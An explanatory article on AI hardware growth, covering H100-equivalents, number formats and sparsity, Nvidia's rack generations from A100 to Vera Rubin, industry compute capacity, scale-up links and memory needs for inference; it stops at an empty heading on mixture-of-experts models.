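# Computing power per rack and the supply of AI hardware

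## What do "compute per rack" and "industry capacity" measure?

Compute is the AI industry's word for computing power, the amount of arithmetic a machine can do in a given time. It comes from AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that about half of the AI chips sold up to late 2025 were GPUs (graphics processing units) from Nvidia, an American chip designer. Alternatives include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

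Developers use these chips for training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside a model to fit a large body of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests.

Compute per rack and industry capacity are two ways to track the growth of AI hardware. The first is the computing power that a manufacturer fits into one cabinet of servers. The second is the total computing power of AI chips worldwide, counting either the chips sold in a year or the chips in operation on a given day.

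### From one chip to the world's supply

Analysts measure the computing power of chips, servers, racks, data centres and the world's total supply in the same unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a rack of the Blackwell generation. Its successor, Rubin, had only recently begun to ship in October 2026, according to Epoch AI. The GB300 rack holds 18 servers, each with four B300 AI chips and two conventional processors, according to the datasheet reproduced by the reseller OpenZeka in *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Epoch AI rates a B300 at about 2.5 H100s, so the rack's 72 AI chips provide roughly 180 H100-equivalents.

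Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. It runs on Trainium chips, so it can be compared with Nvidia's racks only in H100-equivalents, and by that measure it equals nearly 4,000 GB300 racks. It was once the largest known AI data centre, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* now lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the worldwide total sold by the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents.

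| Step | Example | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia B300 | 2.5 |
| Server | 4 B300s | 10 |
| Rack | GB300 NVL72, 72 B300s | 180 |
| Data centre | New Carlisle | 700,000 |
| World | All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million |

### Why one chip has several speeds

The usual measure of a chip's speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. A petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second. Most of the arithmetic in AI is multiplying grids of numbers, and Nvidia's chips have dedicated circuits for this, called tensor cores. In the first version, from 2017, one core multiplied two 4×4 grids and added a third in each tick of the chip's clock, which took 64 multiply-and-add steps, or 128 operations (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

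According to the cloud company Verda, the peak speed of the whole chip is the number of tensor cores times the clock speed times the operations per instruction. This calculation leaves out any delay in getting data to the cores and any drop in clock speed needed to stay within the chip's power limit. Verda notes that GPUs generally can't hold their top clock speed within that limit.

The operations per instruction depend on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need less circuitry and memory, and as a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed.

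Spec sheets include another multiplier, sparsity. Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero, which lets Nvidia quote a higher speed. Developers get the benefit only if they make their model fit this pattern. Engineers call the speed with no zeros skipped "dense".

Dividing the rack figures from Nvidia and Verda by 72 gives the peak speeds of a single B300, in petaFLOP/s:

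| Number format | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 bits | 5 | 10 |
| 4 bits | 15 | 20 |

Every cell describes the same chip, yet the largest figure is eight times the smallest. Comparisons between generations go wrong when they mix figures measured in different ways. The reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists an H100 at about 1 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and 2 at 8 bits, both dense. At the same format, a B300 is therefore 2.5 times as fast, but dividing the B300's highest figure by the H100's 16-bit figure gives a factor of 20.

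"Huang's law", a well-known claim about GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, mixes number formats from 16 bits down to 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the resulting estimate of progress is nearly double their own. On dense 16-bit arithmetic alone, they found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years.

Even labeled speeds can conflict. Nvidia's sheet for the DGX GB300, a packaged version of the same rack, lists an 8-bit speed of 720 petaFLOP/s "without sparsity", while Verda lists the dense speed, which means the same thing, as 360. The lower figure is the one to use because it matches Epoch AI's rating of 2.5 H100s per chip. At about 2 petaFLOP/s per H100, 72 chips come to about 360.

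Whether a rack's computing power grew at all can depend on the number format used to measure it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that only the memory and the 4-bit speed increased from the GB200 rack to the GB300, while the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds stayed the same. The 4-bit speed rose by 50%.

The 4-bit numbers should get some weight, but not immediately, because Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to reach wide use in past cycles. Late in 2025, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* reported no evidence yet that anyone was using Blackwell's low-precision features at scale. A year later, Epoch AI counted both 8 and 4 bits as common formats and saw little or no room to shrink them further. The gain from lower precision therefore looks real but close to used up, and a growth rate that includes it will be hard to repeat.

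### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

The unit needs a fixed number format for the same reason. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of the world figures above, divides a chip's peak dense speed at 8 bits by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 therefore counts as 2.3 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of one. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes that format is widely used for both training and inference. The choice makes little difference for most pairs of chips, because the ratio between their speeds tends to be the same at 8 and 16 bits.

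A more serious weakness is that H100-equivalents don't account for memory. During inference, a chip spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten that wait. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from a venture capital firm, gives the example of the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same FLOP/s. The H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output on Llama 70B, a mid-sized language model, yet both chips count as one H100-equivalent.

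Estimates for the whole industry also diverge. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI programs that work through long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6×. The agentic inference estimate comes from a new index that includes memory and the links between chips. The H100-equivalent therefore understated that year's growth in one important kind of work. Over a longer period it can instead overstate growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth on Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, much more slowly than arithmetic performance.

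The counts are also uncertain. Chip companies rarely disclose unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, estimated prices and analysts' reports. The top of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. It is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in its Amazon numbers. For Huawei, the main Chinese designer, the speed of the chips is uncertain too. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists published 16-bit speeds for the Ascend 910B that range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for the newer 910C, so it assumed twice the 16-bit speed.

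Despite these limits, the unit is good enough to distinguish a doubling of world supply from a tripling, though probably not a 2.5× increase from a 2.7× increase.

### Density per rack, per kilowatt and per square metre

"Density" can mean computing power per rack, per kilowatt of electricity or per unit of floor area, and these can change by different amounts. Suppose an operator moves identical chips from racks of 36 into racks of 72. This adds no chips to the world's supply, but it doubles compute per rack. Compute per kilowatt stays the same because the chips draw the same power. Compute per square metre rises, though by less than double if the hotter racks need more cooling and electrical equipment around them.

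Actual hardware generations combine closer packing with better chips. In Epoch AI's table, an H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B300 up to 1,400. The B300 is 2.5 times as fast, but because it draws up to twice the power, it delivers only about a quarter more compute per kilowatt (1.8 H100-equivalents against 1.4).

A whole site provides less computing power per kilowatt than its chips do, because servers, networks and cooling also need power. Epoch AI's rule is that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. New Carlisle fits this rule, since its Trainium2 chips provide about 1.35 H100-equivalents per kilowatt of chip power and the whole site provides about 0.64 per kilowatt of site power.

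### New capacity and installed stock

New capacity is the computing power of all AI chips sold in a period, while the installed stock is the computing power that has accumulated in data centres. The two can grow at different rates for years, but commentators often quote a growth rate without saying which they mean.

The quarterly sales in Epoch AI's table of January 2026 add up to 5.3 million H100-equivalents for 2024, and to 6.9 million for everything from 2022 to the end of 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that new compute grew 2.7× in 2025, which implies sales of about 14 million and a running total of about 21 million, close to its own rounded figure of 20 million. So the flow grew 2.7× and the total 3.1×. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that sales grow 2.5× in every later year:

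| Year | Sold in the year (millions) | Growth | Total sold (millions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.3 | | 6.9 | |
| 2025 | 14 | 2.7× | 21 | 3.1× |
| 2026 | 36 | 2.5× | 57 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 89 | 2.5× | 146 | 2.6× |
| 2028 | 224 | 2.5× | 370 | 2.5× |

Each year, the total grows by a factor of one plus the ratio of that year's sales to the total at the start of the year. After a boom, such as the one that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, sales are large compared with the existing total, so the total grows faster than sales. The two growth rates converge only after several years of steady growth. If sales stopped growing and stayed at 14 million a year, the total would still grow by a factor of 1.7 in the first year and 1.4 in the second. A slump in chip production would therefore show up in annual sales well before it showed up in the total.

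The count of chips sold also includes some that aren't running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips either, but this makes little difference while most of the stock is under two years old.

Some sources state growth per year and others state a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* in a year, then after *m* months it has grown by *g* to the power *m*/12. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives:

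doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

If computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, it doubles every *m* = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months, so *g* = 2^(12/*m*). In October 2026, Epoch AI measured growth of 2.5× a year in new capacity since 2024, which means doubling about every nine months. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.43 years for a single chip, or about 1.6× a year. Over three years, these rates compound to roughly 35-fold for the largest data centre, 16-fold for new capacity and fourfold for a single chip.

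Compute per rack is the number of chips in the rack times the speed of each, and new capacity is the number of chips sold times their average speed. Faster chips raise both, though capacity rises more slowly at first because buyers keep buying older models for a while. The two can also grow at different rates because the number of chips per rack may increase faster or slower than the number of chips produced. If the computing power of the average rack grew faster than the total computing power sold, fewer racks would be sold each year, which isn't obviously a problem for anyone.

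## How much more computing does each new rack do?

In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is about 29 times as fast as a rack of Nvidia's 2020 servers. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is 63 times as fast. Measuring each rack in the shortest number format that suits its chips gives a factor of about 250.

The table below lists Nvidia's racks since 2020, with dense peak speeds in petaFLOP/s. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip's package, and its bandwidth is how fast the chips can read it. Before 2024, Nvidia's flagship system was the DGX, a server with eight AI chips, and operators chose how many servers to put in a rack. The DGX figures are based on an assumed four servers per rack, or 32 chips.

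| Rack | First shipments | AI chips | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | HBM (TB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four DGX A100 | 2020 | 32 | 10 | 20 | – | 2.6 | 65 | 26 |
| Four DGX H100 | early 2023 | 32 | 32 | 63 | – | 2.6 | 107 | 41 |
| GB200 NVL72 | late 2024 | 72 | 180 | 360 | 720 | 13.4 | 576 | about 120 |
| GB300 NVL72 | mid-2025 | 72 | 180 | 360 | 1,080 | 20 | 576 | about 140 |
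| Vera Rubin NVL72 | autumn 2026 | 72 | 288 | 1,260 | 2,520 | 20.7 | 1,400 | about 180 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber, 2025 plan | late 2027 | 144 | – | 5,000 | 15,000, probably with sparsity | 144 | 4,600 | 600 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber, current plan | 2027 or 2028 | 144 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The A100 had no 8-bit floating-point format, so its 8-bit speed in the table is for whole-number operations. Its memory figures are for the version with 80 gigabytes per chip. Nvidia's specification sheet for Vera Rubin lists no power draw for the rack, but it gives a figure of 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site. That comes to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, or 180 kilowatts per rack, including a share of the site's cooling and networking.

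The first Rubin Ultra row describes the rack that Nvidia announced in March 2025. Its speeds, bandwidth and power come from Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. Nvidia promised 100 petaFLOP/s per chip at 4 bits, twice the 50 that it now lists for a Rubin chip with sparsity, so the rack's 15,000 probably includes sparsity too. If Rubin Ultra had the same ratio of dense to sparse speed as Rubin, the dense figure would be about 10,000. The memory was also unclear. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, found 365 terabytes on one of Nvidia's slides and 150 on another. The rack's 144 chips have 1 terabyte of HBM each, or 144 terabytes in total, so the larger number probably includes the conventional processors' memory.

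### Where the growth comes from

A rack can compute faster by using more chips, more silicon in each chip, faster silicon, or shorter numbers. A chip's circuits are printed on pieces of silicon called dies. The printing machines can't make a die above a certain size, and Nvidia's dies had come close to that limit. With Blackwell, in 2024, Nvidia began putting two dies in one package and connecting them so that they work as a single chip.

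This table splits the growth between generations into those four factors. The last column is their product, which compares the racks with each using its shortest number format: 16 bits for the A100, 8 for the H100 and 4 from Blackwell on.

| Step | Chips per rack | Dies per chip | 16-bit speed per die | Number format | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 2 | 6.3 |
| H100 to GB200 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.26 | 2 | 11.4 |
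| GB200 to GB300 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GB300 to Vera Rubin | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.46 | 2.3 |
| A100 to Vera Rubin | 2.25 | 2 | 6.4 | 8.75 | 252 |

Closer packing contributes a factor of 2.25 to the 252-fold increase, all of it from Nvidia's single move from servers of eight chips to racks of 72. The other three factors make each chip faster, so they would raise the world's supply of computing power even if every chip still sat in an ordinary server. The number of dies per chip has also changed only once. Between the H100 and the GB200, each die became just 26% faster at 16 bits, and most of that generation's gain came from using more silicon.

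The largest factor is the number format. By the usual rule, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 should multiply it by 4. On a Rubin chip, the speed rises 8.75 times, from 4 petaFLOP/s to 35, probably because Nvidia has given more of each new chip to low-precision arithmetic and less to 16-bit arithmetic. GB300 was an early example, with a higher 4-bit speed than GB200 but the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds.

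The split between the last two factors depends on the starting format. A Rubin die is 14 times as fast as an A100 die at 8 bits and 6.4 times as fast at 16 bits.

### Three growth rates from the same racks

Vera Rubin's first quarter of production shipments ran from late July to late October 2026, about 6.3 years after the A100 went on sale in May 2020 and about 3.5 years after the first DGX H100 shipments.

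| Measure | Total growth since the A100 rack | Per year since the A100 rack | Doubling time | Per year since the H100 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16-bit | 29× | 1.7× | 16 months | 1.9× |
| Always 8-bit | 63× | 1.9× | 13 months | 2.4× |
| Shortest format of each generation | 252× | 2.4× | 9.5 months | 2.9× |

All three rates are correct, but they apply to different situations. The 16-bit rate applies to developers whose calculations still need 16-bit numbers. The bottom row applies only to developers who worked in 16 bits in 2020 and have since moved all their work to 4 bits, and Epoch AI found that the industry takes years to adopt a new format. The 8-bit rate is the best single figure for racks running today's typical work.

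The choice of starting date affects the growth rate almost as much as the choice of format. Starting from the H100 raises every rate, because the jump to 72 chips per rack and two dies per chip is then spread over a shorter period. The number of chips per rack hasn't changed since the GB200.

None of these rates applies to work limited by memory. Memory bandwidth per rack has grown about 21-fold since the A100, or 1.6× a year, and memory capacity has grown eightfold, or 1.4× a year. Vera Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of GB300 and almost the same capacity.

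Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, with a quarter of the chips that GB200 needs. That reduction is close to what the 3.5-fold rise in 8-bit and 4-bit speed between the two racks would suggest. Nvidia also claims up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per megawatt, but no speed or memory figure in the table rises tenfold from GB200 to Vera Rubin. The rest of the gain presumably comes from software, faster links between chips and the choice of test, which used one model with long prompts. Nvidia notes that the result may change.

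### Single chips since 2007

Data on racks covers only a short period, so we have to look at single chips for a longer record. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. They took technical figures from Nvidia's documents where possible and otherwise from online databases. For each property, they fitted a curve of constant percentage growth by regressing its logarithm on the year of release. They did this for all 102 GPUs and again for the best performer of each year, chosen by average peak speed at 16, 32 and 64 bits.

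| Property | Doubling time, all 102 GPUs (years) | Doubling time, best GPU of each year (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Memory capacity | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Launch price | 5.03 | 3.39 |
| Rated power | about 15 | 8.45 |

The best chips improved faster than GPUs as a whole, but their prices and power use also rose faster. Across all the GPUs, 16-bit speed rose 62% a year while speed per dollar rose 41% a year, so buyers paid for part of the progress through higher prices. The study doesn't adjust launch prices for inflation.

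The study's trend is an imperfect guide to the next rack for two reasons. First, Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. This jump raises the average for the whole period, but Nvidia can't repeat it. Second, the study counts a package with two dies as one GPU, so Blackwell's doubling of silicon appears as an increase in chip speed.

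The study's power figures also call for caution. It rates the B300 at 1,100 watts, based on Nvidia's eight-chip boards, while Epoch AI lists up to 1,400 watts. Nvidia sells the same chip at different power limits, and the versions in its dense racks tend to have higher limits.

The 16-bit speed of the best chips grew 1.69× a year from 2007 to 2025. From the A100 to Rubin, the 16-bit speed of a single chip grew only about 1.5× a year. Nvidia roughly made up for this slower progress by putting more chips in each rack, so 16-bit speed per rack grew 1.7× a year.

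Del Sozzo and colleagues left out 8-bit and 4-bit speeds because these usually rise in proportion to the 16-bit speed. They noted one exception, the B300, whose 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed on their figures. Rubin, which came out too late for the study, departs further from the pattern, with an 8-bit speed 4.4 times its 16-bit speed instead of the usual 2. A Rubin chip therefore equals about four H100s at 16 bits and almost nine at 8 bits, whereas the choice of format hardly changed the count of H100-equivalents for earlier chips.

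### Names and totals that mislead

Nvidia's product names have made the growth look larger than it is. The number after "NVL" was originally the number of chip packages in the rack, so an NVL72 had 72. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*, Nvidia announced in March 2025 that it would count dies instead, starting with Rubin. Rubin has two dies per package, so the next rack became the Vera Rubin NVL144, though Lockwood points out that it would still have had 72 packages. The existing GB200 rack would also have been an NVL144 under the new rule.

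Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages and sells the rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72. The old names are still in use, but their meanings have changed. heise online's *Kyber Rack* explains that the 576 in "Rubin Ultra NVL576" came from 144 packages with four dies each. In *Nvidia*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report that by March 2026 NVL576 meant a group of eight racks. "Oberon" in the table below is Nvidia's name for the rack design it has used since GB200, and "Kyber" is its planned successor.

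| Name | Meaning in March 2025 | Meaning in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | One Oberon rack, 72 packages with two dies each | One Kyber rack, 144 packages |
| NVL576 | One Kyber rack, 144 packages with four dies each | Eight Oberon racks, 576 packages |

Under the 2025 plan, the number of packages per rack would have doubled from NVL72 through NVL144 to NVL576, and the number of dies would have grown fourfold. The numbers in the names grow eightfold, so they overstate the rack's growth.

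Totals for groups of racks can mislead in the same way. Nvidia advertises a "Vera Rubin POD" with 60 exaFLOP/s, where one exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s. The POD has 40 racks, but its 1,152 Rubin chips fill only 16 NVL72 racks. At 3.6 exaFLOP/s each, those 16 racks provide 57.6 exaFLOP/s. TechRadar's *The battle of the SuperPODs* reports 28.8 exaFLOP/s for a smaller Nvidia cluster of 576 chips, or eight racks, which is also 3.6 exaFLOP/s per rack. Both totals use the 4-bit speed with sparsity. The dense total for the 16 racks is about 40 exaFLOP/s.

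The POD's other 24 racks do different jobs. James's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists racks for conventional processors, storage and networking, along with a rack of 256 processors designed by Groq, a chip company whose technology Nvidia licensed. Patel and colleagues put each Groq processor at 1.2 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, or about 0.3 exaFLOP/s for the rack. This may explain part of the gap between 57.6 and 60 exaFLOP/s, though Nvidia may just have rounded up.

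The Groq rack has a quarter of the peak computing power of a Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia sells it because it can answer a single user very quickly, a benefit that FLOP/s per rack doesn't measure. The rack's processors read from very fast memory on the chip itself, but that memory has little room for a large model and its working data.

### Racks from other companies

Nvidia's competitors also sell or use large groups of connected chips, although these don't always fit in one rack. The 8-bit speeds below come from the manufacturers' specifications, except Huawei's, which is assumed to be twice its published 16-bit speed.

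| System | AI chips | 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | Per chip (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,260 | 17.5 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | about 1,400 | about 20 |
| Google TPU v7, one rack | 64 | 295 | 4.6 |
| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 362 | 2.5 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 600 | about 1.6 |

AMD's Helios is the closest match to Nvidia's rack. According to its specifications, it is slightly faster at 8 bits and has 50% more memory, at 31 terabytes. AMD scheduled it for the second half of 2026. For single chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16 bits and had a 27% higher rated power.

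Google and Amazon already run their systems in their own data centres. A rack of TPU v7 chips is less than a quarter as fast as a Vera Rubin rack, but Google can join up to 9,216 of these chips in one system. Compute per rack is a poor measure of such a design because one system can span many racks.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the clearest example of making up for weaker chips with more of them. It provides about 300 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, compared with 180 for Nvidia's GB200 rack and 288 for Vera Rubin, but it uses more than five times as many chips, spread over 16 cabinets. Each cabinet provides about 19 petaFLOP/s, less than a rack of four DGX H100 servers, Nvidia's hardware of early 2023.

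### After Vera Rubin

In late 2026 Nvidia is shipping both GB300 and Vera Rubin racks. It announced on 17 November that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so more than four fifths came from other products. The typical rack that Nvidia delivered in 2026 therefore did much less computing than the newest one.

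Nvidia's racks after Vera Rubin are still only plans, and the plans have changed a lot. The Kyber rack that Nvidia announced in 2025 would have had 14 times the 8-bit speed of GB300, with twice as many chips, twice as many dies per chip and dies 3.5 times as fast. Vera Rubin now has the faster dies. The remaining factor of four would have to come from more chips and more dies per chip, and reports from 2026 cast doubt on both.

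The trouble with the dies came from packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into one chip. Schilling, in *Probleme beim Packaging*, reported in June 2026 that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra. Ohara (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*, a column on the Japanese technology site ASCII, cites several unnamed sources who said that the base layer connecting the dies warped in more than one direction, wiring came away from the dies, and two rounds of prototypes failed to work. The account of the failure depends on these sources, but anyone can check Ohara's other observation, that Rubin Ultra was missing from the roadmap slide Nvidia showed in June.

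Nvidia's Kyber rack stands its circuit boards upright and connects them through a midplane, a large circuit board in the middle of the rack that replaces thousands of cables. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that the midplane was hard to manufacture and that Kyber had slipped to 2028. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* adds that Nvidia had cancelled its fallback, a pair of current racks joined together, after cloud companies objected to the layout and the work of running it. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) carries the same news, but both articles rely on SemiAnalysis, so they don't confirm each other.

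Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, again said the roadmap was "on track". Neither statement establishes how many dies a Rubin Ultra chip will have. Nvidia may still be pursuing large packages, since it also announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing that it plans to release in 2028. Rubin HPC will have more than 50,000 processing cores, compared with 28,672 in today's Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) infers that it may use four dies.

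Under the 2025 plan, 8-bit compute per rack would have grown fourfold in the year after Vera Rubin. If Kyber instead arrives in 2028 with 144 chips no faster than today's Rubin, the rack would have about 2,500 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. That is twice Vera Rubin's speed after roughly two years, or growth of about 1.4× a year, well below the 1.9× a year since 2020. This is a pessimistic case, because Nvidia would probably make the chips somewhat faster by then.

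Later plans depend more on connecting racks than on adding chips to each one. For Feynman, the generation after Rubin, Patel and colleagues describe an NVL1152 that would use optical links to join eight Kyber racks into one system of 1,152 chips, with each rack still holding 144. They expect the plan to change before the system ships.

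## Why are so many chips joined in one rack?

A large AI model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so operators split it across many. The chips must then exchange results at every layer of the model for each token it generates, and they can do this quickly only over special high-speed links. Nvidia puts 72 chips in a rack mainly so that these links can connect all of them.

Engineers call a group of chips joined by these links a scale-up domain. The domain contains eight chips in an H100 server and 72 in a GB200 or Vera Rubin rack. Data leaving the domain travels over the data centre's slower network, called the scale-out network.

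### What the chips send each other

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters the first layer as a list of thousands of numbers. The layer multiplies this list by large grids of weights, which are numbers set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. After the last layer, the model picks the next token and the process repeats.

Operators can cut every grid into slices and give each chip one slice from every layer. Each chip multiplies the token's list by its slice, which produces only part of the result. The chips then exchange these parts and combine them, and no chip can start the next layer until this exchange ends. A model with 60 layers that writes 35 tokens a second for each user has less than half a millisecond per layer for the memory reads, the arithmetic and the exchange together.

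Operators can instead put different layers on different chips. The chips then communicate far less, so a slower network is enough. But each token still has to pass through the chips one after another, so extra chips let the system serve more users without making any single answer faster. Slicing every layer across the chips does speed up each answer, because all the chips work on the same token at once.

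Each chip in an H100 server can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the others, according to GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*. That figure counts both directions, so the rate is 450 each way. The network between servers carries 3.2 terabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second for each of the eight chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 900 gigabytes per second each way inside the GB200 rack, and 100 outside the domain for a B300. In both generations, the links inside the domain are therefore about nine times as fast as the network, but the number of chips they connect has grown from eight to 72.

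Delay matters as well as bandwidth, because many of these messages are small. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Blackwell's links have several times the delay of those between Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Rubin shortens the delay by cutting the number of back-and-forth messages in each transfer.

### Copper and light

Nvidia's racks use copper for the scale-up links. At the speeds these links run, an electrical signal in an ordinary copper cable fades within a metre or two, so the whole domain has to fit in roughly one rack. Optical fibre reaches much further, but both ends need a device that converts between electricity and light. These devices cost money, use power and sometimes fail. Copper is cheaper and more efficient over short distances, so Nvidia packs its chips closely and accepts the concentrated heat.

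Copper has caused problems too. Ibarra and colleagues recall that Nvidia had many reliability problems with the copper backplane, the wiring at the back of the rack, when it began mass-producing GB200. The reported trouble with the Kyber midplane suggests that going from 72 chips to 144 is also hard.

Google and Huawei already use optical links to build domains larger than one rack, and Nvidia's planned NVL1152 would do the same. If such links become cheap and efficient enough, chips in the same domain will no longer need to be close together. Operators could then spread them out to make cooling easier. Compute per rack might stop growing, or even fall, while domains kept getting larger.

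### How much memory a model needs

A model with two trillion weights at 4 bits each needs about 1 terabyte (TB) of memory. An eight-H100 server has only 640 gigabytes, as Wing notes, so the model needs at least two servers, and some of its traffic has to cross the slower network between servers. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB, so the weights take up less than a tenth of it.

Much of the remaining memory can hold context. For every token in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works out its size for Kimi K2.6, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A user with 8,000 tokens of context needs about 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token. Suppose our two-trillion-parameter model needs the same amount per token, although a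 larger model could well need more. The last three columns give the number of users whose context would fit in memory:

| System | Memory (TB) | Left after weights (TB) | Users at 8,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 262,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-H100 server | 0.64 | weights don't fit | – | – | – |
| Two eight-H100 servers | 1.28 | 0.28 | 1,000 | 60 | 30 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 44,000 | 2,800 | 1,350 |
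| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 70,000 | 4,400 | 2,150 |

With short contexts, a rack reaches the limit of its computing power long before it runs out of memory. Epoch AI calculated that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 reaches that computing limit at about 870 users if each sends a new 8,000-token prompt, and at 130 if each prompt has 25,000 tokens.

AI agents that write code put a different load on the rack. An agent keeps using the same long context and adds a little to it with each step, so the model processes little new text but must keep a lot in memory. At a context length of 262,000 tokens, the GB200 rack has room for 45 times as many users as the two H100 servers, or ten times as many per chip.

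But filling the memory slows down the answers. To write one token for every user, the chips must read the weights and all the stored context. Reading 13.4 TB at the GB200 rack's peak of 576 TB per second takes 23 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 43 tokens a second. Vera Rubin's memory is 2.8 times as fast, according to Ibarra and colleagues, which raises the limit to just under 80. With the lower bandwidth in the earlier table of racks, the limit would be 68. Operators can exceed these limits with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass.

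Storing the weights in fewer bits also helps. Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit number that points to one of eight values in a small table. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this would shrink the weights of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1.49 TB to 1.09 TB, so they would fit on four Rubin chips instead of six. This would save only about 2% of the rack's memory, but the chips would also read less data for each token. Adding more memory is harder, since HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

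### Mixture-of-experts models

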